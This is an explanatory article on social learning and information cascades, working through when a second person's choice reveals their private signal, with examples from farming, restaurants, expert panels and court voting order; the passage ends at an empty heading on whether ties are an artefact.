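# Copying or revealing: when the second person's choice shows what they privately know

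## Two people choosing in turn, and what a choice can reveal

People often learn from what others do without hearing their reasons. A doctor might notice that a colleague has stopped using a treatment, or a buyer might notice which car a local mechanic drives. Economists call this social learning. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), defines it as the updating of beliefs based on the observation of others. The smallest interesting case has two people choosing in turn between the same two options. Each has a private clue about which option is better. The second person sees the first person's choice but not the clue behind it. An onlooker sees both choices but neither clue, and has to work out how much the second choice reveals beyond the first.

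The second person's choice may add as much information as the first did, or none. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a referee who reads a paper for a journal, judges it imperfectly and rejects it. A referee at a second journal hears of the rejection, and since she cannot judge the paper perfectly either, the news should make her more likely to reject it too. If she does, a referee at a third journal knows of two rejections. Both may reflect a judgement of the paper, or the second referee may have only copied the first. In the 1992 paper, the third referee leans still further towards rejection, which is right as long as the second referee's verdict depended at least somewhat on her own reading.

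### The papers of 1992

The question in this form dates from two 1992 papers, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, published in August, and one by Bikhchandani and colleagues, published in October, which mentions that Banerjee had worked independently. Both had forerunners from 1989, an earlier version of Banerjee's paper and a paper by Welch on sequential sales. Before then, economists had mostly studied how people learn from market prices, or from one another in very small groups. Sociologists and anthropologists had modelled influence in large populations, but the people in their models followed mechanical rules, such as averaging their neighbours' opinions. In the 1992 models, a whole line of people choose in order, each reasoning about what the earlier choices meant, and the papers work out how this affects later choices.

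Both papers offer an explanation of why people behave alike. Earlier explanations were that society punishes deviants, that people gain by doing what others do (such as driving on the same side of the road), or that they like to conform. Neither model needs any of these. Each person gets the full return on her own choice and gains nothing from others making the same choice. If she still imitates, it can only be because the earlier choice is evidence about which option is better. Her choice is then poorer evidence for the next person, and this side effect, which Banerjee called the "herd externality", gave rise to the field.

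### The set-up

The survey calls the first three people in line Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are farmers who must each sow one of two kinds of seed, H or L. One kind does better on the local soil, but nobody knows which. The state is H if seed H is better and L if seed L is better. At the outset, the two states are equally likely.

Each farmer has a small test plot that nobody else can see. The result is her private signal, written h if it favours seed H and l if it favours seed L. The signal favours the better seed with probability p, called its precision, which lies between 1/2 (a useless plot) and 1 (a perfect one). In the examples here, p is 2/3 unless stated otherwise.

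The signals are independent once the state is fixed, so bad luck on Ann's plot doesn't affect Bob's. They still tend to match, because each is more likely to be right than wrong. Two plots of precision 2/3 give the same signal with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9.

Ann sows first. Bob sees her field, but not her plot, and then sows his own. Carol only watches, and she sees both fields but neither plot. A farmer earns one unit for sowing the better seed and nothing for the worse, so it makes sense to sow the seed more likely to be better. Everyone knows how reliable the plots are and how the others reason. Theorists still start from this setup. The baseline model in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) has two equally likely states, two actions, the same payoffs of one or zero, and people who each see one private signal and every earlier action.

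### Odds, and why the first choice is transparent

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of L, so a probability of 2/3 is odds of 2 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

odds of H after the evidence = odds of H before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the state is H, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is L. A ratio above 1 favors H, a ratio below 1 favors L, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a medical example, in which the ratio for a positive test is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The same calculation applies to a test plot. At precision 2/3, the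 plot shows h two times in three when H is the better seed and one time in three when it is not, so the ratio for h is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. For l it is 1/2.

Ann starts with odds of 1 to 1. If her plot shows h, her odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3, and she sows H. If it shows l, they become 1 to 2 and she sows L. Someone who saw h on two plots would double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. One h and one l cancel, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. So when signals are equally precise, only the difference between the number of h's and l's matters, and five h's and three l's give the same odds as two h's alone.

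Ann always sows H after h and L after l, so anyone who sees her field knows what her plot showed. When she sows H, the public belief, meaning the probability an onlooker gives to H from the choices alone, rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

Choosing first does not guarantee that Ann's choice reveals what she privately knows. Suppose everyone had begun at 3 to 1 in favour of H, perhaps because the next valley has grown it for years. If Ann's plot then showed l, her odds would fall only to 3 to 2, and she would still sow H. Nobody could tell from her field what her plot had shown, even though she had no one to copy.

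### What makes a choice informative

Bob's field is harder to read, because two things went into his decision. Carol already knows one of them, Ann's choice, and has counted it. What she needs is the likelihood ratio of Bob's choice with Ann's choice held fixed:

P(Bob's choice, given Ann's choice, if the state is H) ÷ P(Bob's choice, given Ann's choice, if the state is L)

If the ratio is 1, Carol learns nothing about Bob's plot from his field, and her odds don't change. If it is anything else, Bob's choice is informative, meaning that with some probability he would have chosen differently had his signal been different.

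A line of algebra shows that these two descriptions pick out the same cases. Given Ann's choice, let x be the probability that Bob sows H when his own plot shows h, and let y be the probability that he does so when it shows l. If the state is H, he sows H with probability px + (1 − p)y. If the state is L, the probability is (1 − p)x + py. The difference is (2p − 1)(x − y). Since p is above 1/2, the difference is zero only if x = y, meaning Bob sows H equally often whatever his plot shows.

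The table works this out for three habits Bob might have, all for the case in which Ann has sown H.

| Bob's habit after Ann sows H | He sows H, if H is better | He sows H, if L is better | Ratio for his sowing H | Carol's odds after two H fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes by his own plot | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Overrides a contrary plot one time in four | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3 to 1 |
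| Sows H whatever his plot shows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

Carol sees the same two fields in every row, but her confidence that H is the better seed falls from 80 per cent to 75 and then to 67. In the bottom row, it is the same as it was after Ann's choice alone. So Carol cannot interpret Bob's choice without some idea of how he makes it. The theory assumes that he reasons correctly and wants the better seed. With real people, she would have to find out how they choose.

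In the middle row, how much Bob reveals depends on which seed he sows. Sowing H only partly reveals his signal, because his plot probably showed h but may have shown l. If he sows L, against Ann's choice, his plot must have shown l, because he never sows L after an h. The ratio for L is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, the same as if Carol had seen the l herself. In the bottom row Bob never sows L, so Carol could not compute a ratio if she saw him do it. The theory needs an extra assumption for such surprises. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that later people carry on as though the person had made the expected choice, which amounts to treating the surprise as a mistake.

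A choice can reveal only part of a signal even when the chooser doesn't waver. The 1992 paper describes a choice as telling others only that the signal was one of those that would have led to it. If every possible signal would have led to it, the choice conveys nothing. If the plots gave a yield on a scale of one to ten, a farmer with two seeds to choose from could at most sort the ten results into two groups, and Carol would learn only which group the result was in. What Ann plants in her field reveals her plot's result completely because there happen to be as many seeds as there are results. In Banerjee's model, the options are all the points on a line from 0 to 1, only one of them pays, and some people have no signal. He assumes that a first mover without a signal picks 0, so anyone who sees her pick another point knows that she had a signal and what it was.

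### Agreeing, copying, cascades and herds

Bob agrees with Ann if he sows what she sowed, whatever their plots showed. Suppose both plots showed h. Combining Ann's h with his own, Bob puts the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of H and sows H. If his plot had shown l, the odds would have been even, and he would have sown L, because the survey assumes that a person who finds both options equally good follows her own signal. So Bob agreed with Ann without copying her, and Carol can count his choice as evidence from a second plot.

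Copying is making the predecessor's choice whatever one's own signal says. Suppose again that both plots show h, but that Bob would have followed Ann regardless. He sows H, which matches his signal but reveals nothing about it. A Bob whose choice depended on his signal would also have sown H, and the two would have chosen differently only if Bob's plot had shown l. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of copying, especially among people with accurate signals. Two farmers who each went strictly by their own plots would agree 5/9 of the time at a precision of 2/3 and 82 per cent of the time at a precision of 0.9.

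A person is in an information cascade when her best choice is the same for every signal she could have. Carol is in one if Ann and Bob have both sown H and each went by their own plot. Her odds start at 4 to 1 in favor of H, and an l on her own plot would lower them only to 2 to 1, so H would still be the better bet. What she sows then adds nothing to what the first two choices showed, so Dan, who is next, faces the same problem and makes the same choice.

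People can copy without being in a cascade. If Bob had an excellent plot, with precision 0.9, an l on it would take his odds from Ann's 2 to 1 down to 2 to 9, and he should sow L. If he followed Ann out of deference, he would be copying against his own interest. Someone in a cascade may also not copy. Carol might sow L out of pride in her plot, and Ann, in the case where everyone began at 3 to 1, had no one to copy.

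A herd is a run in which everyone from some point on makes the same choice. The farmers' herd starts along with Carol's cascade, which is probably why the two words are so often used interchangeably. When signals vary more in strength, one can occur without the other. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed that cascades might never arise even though herds must. Everyone in such a herd would have chosen differently given a strong enough contrary signal, but nobody got one. Each further choice is then still slightly informative, and the public belief keeps changing even though behaviour doesn't, a possibility that *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) describes. A cascade can also involve just one person and produce no herd, if the next in line has a much better signal and chooses differently.

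The literature uses "herd" and "cascade" inconsistently. Banerjee's "herd behavior" means people doing what others do instead of using their own information, which is close to what is now usually called a cascade. In the 2010 paper, a single agent "herds" when her action does not depend on her signal, and a "cascade" occurs when the public belief has stopped moving. A record of choices alone may not show which of the two has occurred. To tell them apart in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) had to elicit their subjects' beliefs as well as their decisions.

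### Seeing the signal or seeing only the choice

Suppose Carol could look at the plots. She would no longer need to see the fields, because a farmer's choice adds no information about the seeds beyond the signals behind it. It would not matter to her whether Bob copied. If Ann's plot showed h and Bob's showed l, Carol would be at level odds even if both farmers had planted H.

If Bob copies Ann, Carol, watching from the road, is correct to put the odds at 2 to 1 for H. Take nine occasions on which Ann's plot shows h. On average, Bob's plot also shows h on five of them, and H is the better seed on four of those five. His plot shows l on the other four, and H is better on two of those. H is therefore better on six of the nine occasions, which matches Carol's odds. But because Bob copies, she can no longer tell the five occasions from the four. Wolitzky (2022), in the lecture slides *Observational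 Learning and Herd Behavior*, describes a signal that never shows in anyone's choice as "lost to society".

Bob might say anything about his plot, but he has to live off his field, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that actions may convey the most credible information for that reason. They also compare a world in which people see earlier signals with one in which they see only earlier choices. For any given sequence of signals, people behave identically in both until a cascade begins, so up to that point the fields are as useful to Carol as the plots. After that, in the world where people see only choices, new plots no longer affect what anyone chooses.

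Bob could prevent the loss by always following the result from his own plot, and Banerjee points out that the people who choose after him would be better off if he did. But Bob chooses seed for his own harvest, so his choice reveals that result only if a bad one could have changed his mind about Ann's seed.

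## The condition: can a contrary signal outweigh the first choice?

Whether a bad result on his plot could change Bob's mind depends on how strongly the evidence already favours Ann's seed. Bob takes the odds of H that everyone held at the outset, multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of Ann's choice and then by the likelihood ratio of his own signal. He sows H if

prior odds × ratio of Ann's choice × ratio of Bob's signal > threshold

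The threshold is Bob's loss from wrongly sowing H divided by his loss from wrongly sowing L. When the two losses are equal, the threshold is 1, so he sows whichever seed is more likely to be better. If wrongly sowing H would lose him three times as much as wrongly sowing L, he needs odds above 3 to 1 that H is better before he sows it.

Everyone can work out the first two factors. Their product is the public belief after Ann's choice, expressed as odds. Only Bob knows the last factor. His signal can be h or l, so there are two products to compare with the threshold. If the product is above the threshold for h and below it for l, Carol can infer Bob's signal from what he sows. If both products are above the threshold, he sows H whatever his signal, and if both are below, he sows L. When Ann has sown H because of her own plot, an h from Bob's plot can only strengthen the case for H, so Carol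 only needs to check whether an l would have brought the product below the threshold.

With a threshold of 1 and a signal of precision p, Bob's choice reveals his signal if the public belief in H lies between 1 − p and p. If his plot has precision 0.6, it can still decide his choice while the public belief is between 40 and 60 per cent. In the opening example, Ann's H moves the public belief to 2/3, which equals Bob's precision, so only the tie rule determines what he does. Any small change to the example removes the tie.

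### A slight lean towards one option

Banerjee illustrates his argument with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better, which is odds of 1.04 to 1. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with a private signal favouring A or B, and all the signals are equally precise. He gives no figure for their precision, so this section again assumes 2/3.

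Suppose the first person's signal favours A. She goes to A, and the public odds rise to 2.08. If the second person's signal favours B, it halves the odds to 1.04, still above 1, so she goes to A too. She would have gone there with either signal, so the third person, who sees two people in A, still faces odds of 2.08. In Banerjee's story, the first person has the only signal for A and the other 99 all have signals for B. All hundred end up in A, although the signals together make it practically certain that B is better.

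Suppose the first person's signal favours B. She goes to B, and the odds of A fall to 0.52. A signal for A then doubles the odds to 1.04 and the second person goes to A, while a signal for B halves them to 0.26 and she goes to B. This time her choice reveals her signal completely. If the one person with a signal for A had come second in Banerjee's crowd, she would have gone to A and the other 99 to B.

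Two equal and opposite signals cancel, so even a small lean determines the choice. A lean of a hundredth of a percentage point would have the same effect as the lean of two percentage points.

### Unequal costs and lopsided signals

Unequal costs have the same effect as starting odds that favor one choice. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, adopting costs C and returns either 1 or 0. A person should adopt if she thinks the chance of success is greater than C, which means odds above C/(1 − C). They mostly set C at 1/2, which gives a threshold of 1, but at a cost of 3/4 the threshold is 3. Suppose the starting odds are even and everyone's signal has precision 0.8, and so a likelihood ratio of 4. The first person adopts after a good signal, because 4 is more than 3. If the second then has a bad signal, the odds return to 1 and she rejects, so her choice reveals her signal. If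 the first person rejects, however, a good signal only brings the odds back to 1, and the second rejects as well. So when a product is expensive, the second person copies a refusal whatever her signal, but after a purchase she buys only if her own signal is good.

Signals can also be lopsided. Suppose a farmer who tests a new seed sees a bumper crop with probability 0.5 if the seed is better than the old one (state H) and 0.1 if it isn't (state L). A bumper crop is strong evidence for H, with a likelihood ratio of 5. An ordinary crop is weak evidence for L, with a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 5/9, because it happens half the time even with a better seed. Starting from even odds, Ann adopts the seed after a bumper crop and rejects it after an ordinary one.

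If Ann adopts, the odds are 5 to 1, and an ordinary crop on Bob's plot lowers them only to 2.8 to 1, so he adopts whichever crop he gets. If Ann rejects, the odds are 5 to 9. A bumper crop raises them to 2.8 to 1 and Bob adopts, while an ordinary crop lowers them to 0.31 to 1 and he rejects. Bob therefore copies Ann when she adopts, but his choice reveals his signal when she rejects.

*Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) gives the exact limits for signals of this sort. Let p₁ be the probability of a good signal when the product is good and p₂ the probability of a bad signal when it is bad. If the odds that the product is good start even, the next person copies a purchase once earlier choices have raised the odds above p₂/(1 − p₁), and copies a refusal once earlier choices have lowered them below (1 − p₂)/p₁. For the new seed, these limits are 1.8 and 0.2. One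 adoption raises the odds above the upper limit. Successive rejections lower them to 0.56, 0.31 and 0.17, so the next farmer rejects the seed whatever her plot shows only after three rejections in a row.

Wu and colleagues also found that better signals can make people less likely to settle on the right choice. When p₁ and p₂ are both 0.7, the people in their model do so with probability 0.84. If one of the two is very slightly higher, the probability drops to about 0.75. When both are exactly 0.7, one good and one bad signal balance, and people in the model then follow their own signal. After the slight increase, the signals no longer balance, and the second person starts copying one of the first person's two possible choices.

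In all three examples, the restaurants, the expensive product and the new seed, Ann and Bob receive the same kind of signal, so one favourable and one unfavourable signal give the same odds whoever received which. Those odds are 1.04 for the restaurants, 2.8 for the new seed, and 1 for the expensive product, where the threshold is 3. Mixed evidence therefore favours restaurant A, adopting the seed, and refusing the product. If the first person took the favoured option, the second person copies whatever their own signal, but if the first person took the other option, a contrary signal changes the second person's choice. So the second person copies after exactly one of the two possible first choices, unless the mixed evidence falls exactly on the threshold. Someone who sees two people in restaurant A has the evidence of only one signal, while someone who sees two people in restaurant B has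 the evidence of two.

### When one person is better informed

If the odds start out even and the signals are symmetric but not equally precise, whether a contrary signal outweighs the first choice depends on whether Ann or Bob has the better plot, not on which seed Ann sows. Suppose Ann's plot has precision 0.7, a ratio of 2.33, and Bob's has 0.6, a ratio of 1.5. If Ann sows H, a contrary signal lowers Bob's odds on H from 2.33 to 1.56, so he still sows H. Because he would sow H whichever result he had, Carol stays at 70 per cent.

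If they swap places and Ann sows H, the odds on H rise to 1.5. A contrary signal then lowers Bob's odds to 0.64, so he sows L. Carol can therefore infer both signals from their fields. If the fields match, she gives that seed a 78 per cent chance of being the better one, and if they differ, she gives Bob's seed a 61 per cent chance.

A tiny difference in precision can determine whether Bob copies Ann. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that, if everyone after the first person has the same precision, a first person who is slightly worse informed than the rest leaves everyone from the third person on better off than one who is slightly better informed. Suppose the others all have precision 2/3. If Ann's is slightly higher, Bob and everyone after him copy her, and each is right about 67 per cent of the time. If it is slightly lower, Bob goes by his own plot. He is still right 67 per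 cent of the time, but Carol can combine two revealing choices with her own signal and is right 74 per cent of the time.

They conclude that anyone who wants to introduce a better sanitary method in a village, for example, should persuade the best-informed people first. They cite two field studies from the 1950s in which such efforts succeeded more often when they went through community leaders. That is consistent with the theory, though people may also follow leaders because of their prestige and power.

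The group would often do better if its best-informed members chose late. A well-informed person who chooses after others have begun copying may end the copying and reveal new information. The 1992 paper therefore suggests that it may be desirable for people with the least precise information to choose first and those with the most precise to choose last, but adds that it is hard to see how such an order would arise by itself.

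### Who should speak first

Some courts have had their least important judges speak first. The Mishnah, the early code of rabbinic law, has the court ask the eldest judge first in non-capital cases but begin with the judges "sitting at the side" in capital ones (*Tractate Sanhedrin*, translated by Danby, 1919). Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36*, a page of the Talmud with translation and explanation, says that the least important judges sat there. It traces the rule to a verse in Exodus, read as a command not to dispute the greatest judge. If he spoke first and found the accused guilty, nobody would acquit. The rule was partly meant to protect the accused, since the special procedures for capital cases were intended to make acquittal more likely.

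The court of Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, who compiled the Mishnah, always began with its junior judges. Hadran explains that his stature was so great that no one would have dared to contradict him. *Sanhedrin 36a-b* (2017) offers another possible reason, that his court's rulings would set the law for later generations and so deserved the same care as capital cases.

The Talmud also discusses a rule that, in capital and monetary cases, a court counts a teacher and his student as one opinion, because it assumes the student will repeat the teacher's view. But students who learned the legal traditions from their teacher and can reason about them for themselves count separately. This is close to the condition for an informative choice, because a student's vote adds information only if he could have voted differently from his teacher.

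The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions that some present-day courts, such as those of the US Navy, also vote from the most junior member to the most senior. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) quotes a reference work on the US Supreme Court, according to which the justices discuss a case from the most senior to the most junior. They used to vote afterwards in the opposite order, reportedly to spare the junior justices pressure from their seniors. More recently, their opening comments have usually served as their votes, so the senior justices vote first.

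Ottaviani and Sørensen worked out when junior-first is the best order. In their model, experts with two-valued signals speak once each, in a fixed order, and then someone makes a decision. The experts care about looking well informed, but with signals this simple, each says what a person who only wanted to be right would say, so the results also apply to Ann and Bob. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare the decision with the one that someone who saw every signal would make.

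With two experts of precision 0.7 and 0.6 and even starting odds, the decision follows the better expert's signal in either order, because that signal outweighs the other. Putting the weaker expert first reveals both signals, but this helps only if more evidence comes in later, such as the signal of a third expert of precision 0.65. If the 0.7 expert speaks first, the other two agree with her whatever they have seen, and the decision is right 70 per cent of the time. If the three speak in order of increasing precision, it is right 72 per cent of the time, because the two weaker experts together can outweigh the strongest. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved more generally that any order gives the best decision if the best expert's signal outweighs all the others combined, and that otherwise letting her speak first sometimes gives the wrong one.

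Sometimes the stronger expert should still speak first. Suppose everyone begins at 3 to 1 in favour of H, and the two experts have precision 0.6 and 0.8. If the weaker one speaks first, he says H whatever he saw, because a contrary signal only lowers his odds to 2 to 1. The stronger one then decides the matter alone and is right 80 per cent of the time. If the stronger one speaks first and says L, the odds drop to 0.75. A signal for H from the weaker expert then raises them to 1.125 and changes the decision. With this order, the final decision is right 81 per cent of the time. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis on two experts of unequal skill, concludes that senior-first generally pools the relevant information better than junior-first. Ottaviani and Sørensen's analysis also favours this order when there are only two experts and nothing follows.

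Junior-first can also fail in a larger group that starts from even odds. Their example has four experts, A to D, whose signals have ratios of 5/3, 9/5, 25/9 and 5, or precisions of about 0.63, 0.64, 0.74 and 0.83. Suppose the first three have signals for H and D has one for L. All four signals together give odds of 1.67 in favour of H. If the experts speak from weakest to strongest, A and B both say H and the odds reach 3. C's signal has a ratio of only 2.78, so he would say H whatever he had seen, and his statement adds no information. D then says L, which brings the odds to 0.6, and the group chooses L. If D speaks third and C last, the odds are 0.6 before C speaks. What C says now depends on his signal, so his H raises the odds to 1.67 and the group chooses H.

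With five or more experts there may be no speaking order that always works. If they are all about equally good, two who agree outweigh the next one, so everyone copies once the first two speakers agree. A group of five then decides wrongly whenever the other three had signals against those two. Ottaviani and Sørensen also give a case in which making a member better informed leads to worse decisions, even if the chair then picks the best order for the new group. Asking everyone at once, without letting them hear one another, would solve the problem if the starting odds are even, because each expert would report her own signal. It would not help the pair who began at 3 to 1, because the weaker expert reveals her signal only after the stronger one has brought the odds closer to even.

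### Not knowing how good the first signal was

All these calculations assume that Bob knows how precise Ann's signal is and that Carol knows the precision of both. This is a strong assumption, and Bob can manage with less. In the model of Ottaviani and Sørensen, some experts are more able than others, but nobody knows which, including the experts themselves, so everyone uses the expected precision. If Ann and Bob start from even odds, the expected precision of Ann's signal is also all Bob needs. Suppose Ann's plot is equally likely to have precision 0.9 or to be worthless at 0.5, and neither of them can tell which. Her choice is then worth exactly as much to him as one from a plot of precision 0.7, the average of the two. If his own plot has precision 0.6, he should copy her, even though there is an even chance that her plot is worthless.

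Bob may also be wrong about how good Ann's plot is. If its precision is 0.55 and he thinks it is 0.7, he copies her and is right 55 per cent of the time. He would have been right 60 per cent of the time if he had followed his own plot. Carol needs to know how good Bob thinks Ann's plot is to judge whether he copied her, and how good it actually is to judge how reliable Ann's choice is.

Suppose Bob knows the precision of Ann's plot but Carol doesn't. Carol thinks 0.7 and 0.55 are equally likely, and Bob's own signal has a precision of 0.6. Ann sows H, which raises Carol's belief in H to 62.5 per cent. Bob copies Ann if her plot's precision is 0.7 and follows his own signal if it is 0.55. If he also sows H, Carol can't tell whether he copied Ann or followed his own signal, so her belief rises only to 68 per cent. If he sows L, she learns both his signal and that the precision of Ann's plot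 is 0.55, because he would have copied Ann if it were 0.7. Her belief in H then falls to 45 per cent.

People probably know more about their own signals than about anyone else's. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (Ban and Koren, 2020) models this by letting each person know her own precision while the others know only how precision varies across people. In one example, precision is spread evenly between 1/2 and 2/3. If Ann sows H, the public belief in H rises to the average precision, 7/12 (58 per cent). If Bob's signal is contrary, he copies her when his own precision is below 7/12 and sows L when it is above.

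Carol doesn't know which side of the line Bob is on, so she learns something from his choice either way. If he sows H, as Ann did, his choice has a ratio of 1.18, against 1.4 for Ann's, and Carol is at 62 per cent for H. If he sows L, the ratio is 0.6 and she falls to 46 per cent. Bob's L counts for more than Ann's H because he would overturn her choice only if his plot were better than average.

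Ban and Koren assume that people know how precision is distributed and average over it. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a 2021 model by Chen in which people know their own precision but not that of others, and dislike this uncertainty enough to judge each option by its worst case. If someone goes against her predecessors, the worst case is that they were very well informed, whereas if she follows them, it is only that she wastes her own noisy signal. She may therefore copy them even when her signal is very strong and she would have gone against them had she known how little they knew.

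## When the two signals cancel exactly

If the odds start even and Bob's plot is exactly as precise as Ann's, a contrary result on his plot cancels the evidence from her choice, however precise the two plots are. Bob then has an even chance of being right with either seed, so his wish to sow the better one gives him no reason to prefer H or L. Theorists therefore add a tie rule, an assumption about what a person does when both options look equally good.

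The tie-breaking rule makes no difference to Bob himself. With plots of precision 2/3, he is right two times in three under any rule. A proof in *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) relies on the fact that an indifferent person gets the same payoff however she breaks the tie. The rule does affect Carol, who sows after seeing both fields. If her plot also has precision 2/3, she is right 20 times in 27 when Bob goes by his own plot at a tie, 19 times when he flips a coin and 18 times when he follows Ann.

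### What Bob's choice is worth under each rule

Let q be the probability that Bob sows Ann's seed when his own plot contradicts it. Suppose Ann has sown H. Bob always sows H if his plot shows h, and does so with probability q if it shows l, so the likelihood ratio of his sowing H is

[p + (1 − p)q] ÷ [(1 − p) + pq]

If Bob always goes by his own plot, q is 0 and the ratio is p/(1 − p), the same as if Carol had seen an h on his plot. If he always follows Ann, q is 1 and the ratio is 1. If he flips a coin, q is 1/2 and the ratio is (1 + p)/(2 − p).

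| What Bob does at a tie | Ratio of his H after Ann's H | The ratio at p = 2/3 | Carol's belief in H after two H fields | Chance that Carol is in a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by his own plot | p/(1 − p) | 2 | 80% | 5/9 |
| Flips a coin | (1 + p)/(2 − p) | 1.25 | 71% | 7/9 |
| Follows Ann | 1 | 1 | 67% | 1 |

Of nine occasions when Ann's plot shows h, Bob's plot agrees on five, and he sows H on all five. On the other four he tosses a coin, so he sows H on two of them. H is the better seed on four of the first five and one of these two, so Bob is right on five of the seven occasions when he sows H, or 71 per cent.

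When Bob sows L, he reveals that his signal was l, because he never sows L after an h. After an l he sows it half the time whichever seed is better, so his L has the same likelihood ratio as the l itself, (1 − p)/p. Carol is then back at even odds and, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the 1992 paper, in the same position as Ann was. The same holds for any q below 1. Under a coin flip, Bob's H is weaker evidence than an h, because he also sows H half the time after an l.

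If Bob's habit is to follow Ann, Carol should never see him sow L after Ann sows H. If he does so when there is no tie, Carol might treat it as a mistake. At a tie, it is more likely that his plot showed l, because sowing L would then leave his expected payoff unchanged, whereas it would lower his payoff if his plot showed h.

The tie-breaking rule can change what Carol should do. Suppose she sees two H fields and her own plot, with precision 0.75, shows l, which divides the odds of H by 3. If Bob follows his own plot at ties, the odds are then 4 to 3 in favour of H, and she should sow H. If he flips a coin, they are 6 to 5 in favour of L, and she should sow L.

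Even the same authors have used different tie rules. In their simplest 1992 example, an indifferent person flips a coin. In the general model of the same paper, an indifferent person always adopts, an assumption made to simplify the notation. In one version of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, Bob tosses a fair coin, while in another he follows his own signal. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) note in *How fragile are information cascades?* that the usual textbook model differs from the 1992 original only in its tie rule.

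Always adopting at a tie favours an option rather than a person. If Ann adopts, Bob adopts whatever his signal, because an unfavourable one only leaves him indifferent, so his choice reveals nothing about it. If Ann rejects, a favourable signal leaves Bob indifferent and he adopts, while an unfavourable one makes him reject, so his choice reveals his signal. A slight lean towards adoption in the starting odds would have the same effect.

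### How soon the copying starts

If Bob follows his own plot when the signals cancel, Carol is in a cascade whenever the two plots gave the same result, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)², or 5/9 at a precision of 2/3. If he flips a coin instead, she is in a cascade whenever the two fields match. They match every time the plots agreed and half the time they didn't, so the probability rises to 5/9 + 2/9 = 7/9. Bob's field is then weaker evidence, but two matching fields are still enough to make her copy. A contrary result on her own plot lowers the odds that the matching choice is right from 2.5 to 1.25, and these odds stay above 1 for any p above 1/2.

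If Bob always follows Ann, their fields always match. Carol's odds are then only 2 to 1, so an l on her plot leaves her at a tie too. She copies out of the same habit as Bob, and so does everyone after her. The hundredth person has no more reason to stay with Ann's seed than Bob did, since anyone whose plot contradicts Ann's would expect to do just as well by switching.

The tie-breaking rule matters less when signals are more precise, because ties are rarer. At a precision of 0.9, the two plots disagree 18 per cent of the time. Carol is in a cascade with probability 82 per cent if Bob breaks ties by following his own plot, and 91 per cent if he flips a coin.

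When signals are poor, the tie-breaking rule makes a large difference, which explains why two figures from the same group of authors seem to disagree. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues used the coin flip and calculated that even when signals are barely better than chance, the probability that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1 per cent. In their survey, people follow their own signals in a tie, and it takes about twenty people for the probability to fall that low. With signals this weak, two people in a row choose differently a quarter of the time under the coin flip, and half the time if each follows her own signal.

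### Why Banerjee has people follow their own signals

Ties can also occur in Banerjee's model, in which the options are points on a line and only one yields a return. A signal indicates one point, and a false signal could indicate any point. If the first person has picked one point and the second person's signal indicates another, the two points are equally likely to be right. Banerjee assumes that the second person then follows her own signal. He chose this and two further assumptions about ties to make herding as unlikely as possible, so the tie rules are not the cause of the herds that still arise.

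In a footnote, Banerjee calls the assumption "not entirely innocuous". If an indifferent person joined her predecessors whatever her signal, the next person would learn nothing from her choice. The next person with a signal would then be just as indifferent, and if everyone in that position joined, almost everybody would end up following the first person. This is also an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only her own behaviour. People would typically fare worse in it because there would be more herding, and he says his assumption amounts to studying the best of the possible equilibria.

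The assumption also determines how much evidence the second person's agreement provides in his model. Suppose that half of all people have a signal, that half of the signals are right, and that a person with no signal follows her predecessor. If the first person's point is right, the second person picks it with probability 3/4, either because she has no signal (1/2) or because her signal is for the same point (1/4). If the point is wrong, she picks it with probability 1/2, only when she has no signal, since two false signals are practically never for the same point. Her agreement is therefore 1.5 times as likely when the point is right as when it is wrong. If indifferent people followed their predecessors, she would always pick the first person's point, and the ratio would be 1.

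Morone (2008), in *Simple model of herd behaviour, a comment*, changed one of Banerjee's three assumptions and found that this did not dramatically change the overall probability of herding. It did make people's best strategies depend on the model's parameters, and it allowed herds to reverse, but only if they were on the wrong option.

Koessler and Ziegelmeyer (2000), in *Tie-breaking Rules and Informational Cascades*, make the stronger claim that cascades in the other 1992 model depend heavily on the coin flip, and that without this convention there are other equilibria in which cascades need not occur. Suppose, for example, that Bob instead follows Ann at a tie, but Carol goes by her own plot. After two H fields, Carol's odds are 2 to 1 in favor of H. An l from her own plot makes them even, so she sows L. Two matching choices no longer start a cascade, and Carol's field reveals what her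 plot showed, even though all three farmers have chosen as well as they could.

Someone at an exact tie can copy or not copy without making a mistake, so her choice doesn't test whether she reasons as the theory assumes. Experimenters can still record which choice people tend to make, but Koessler and Ziegelmeyer recommend other designs.

### Are ties an artefact?

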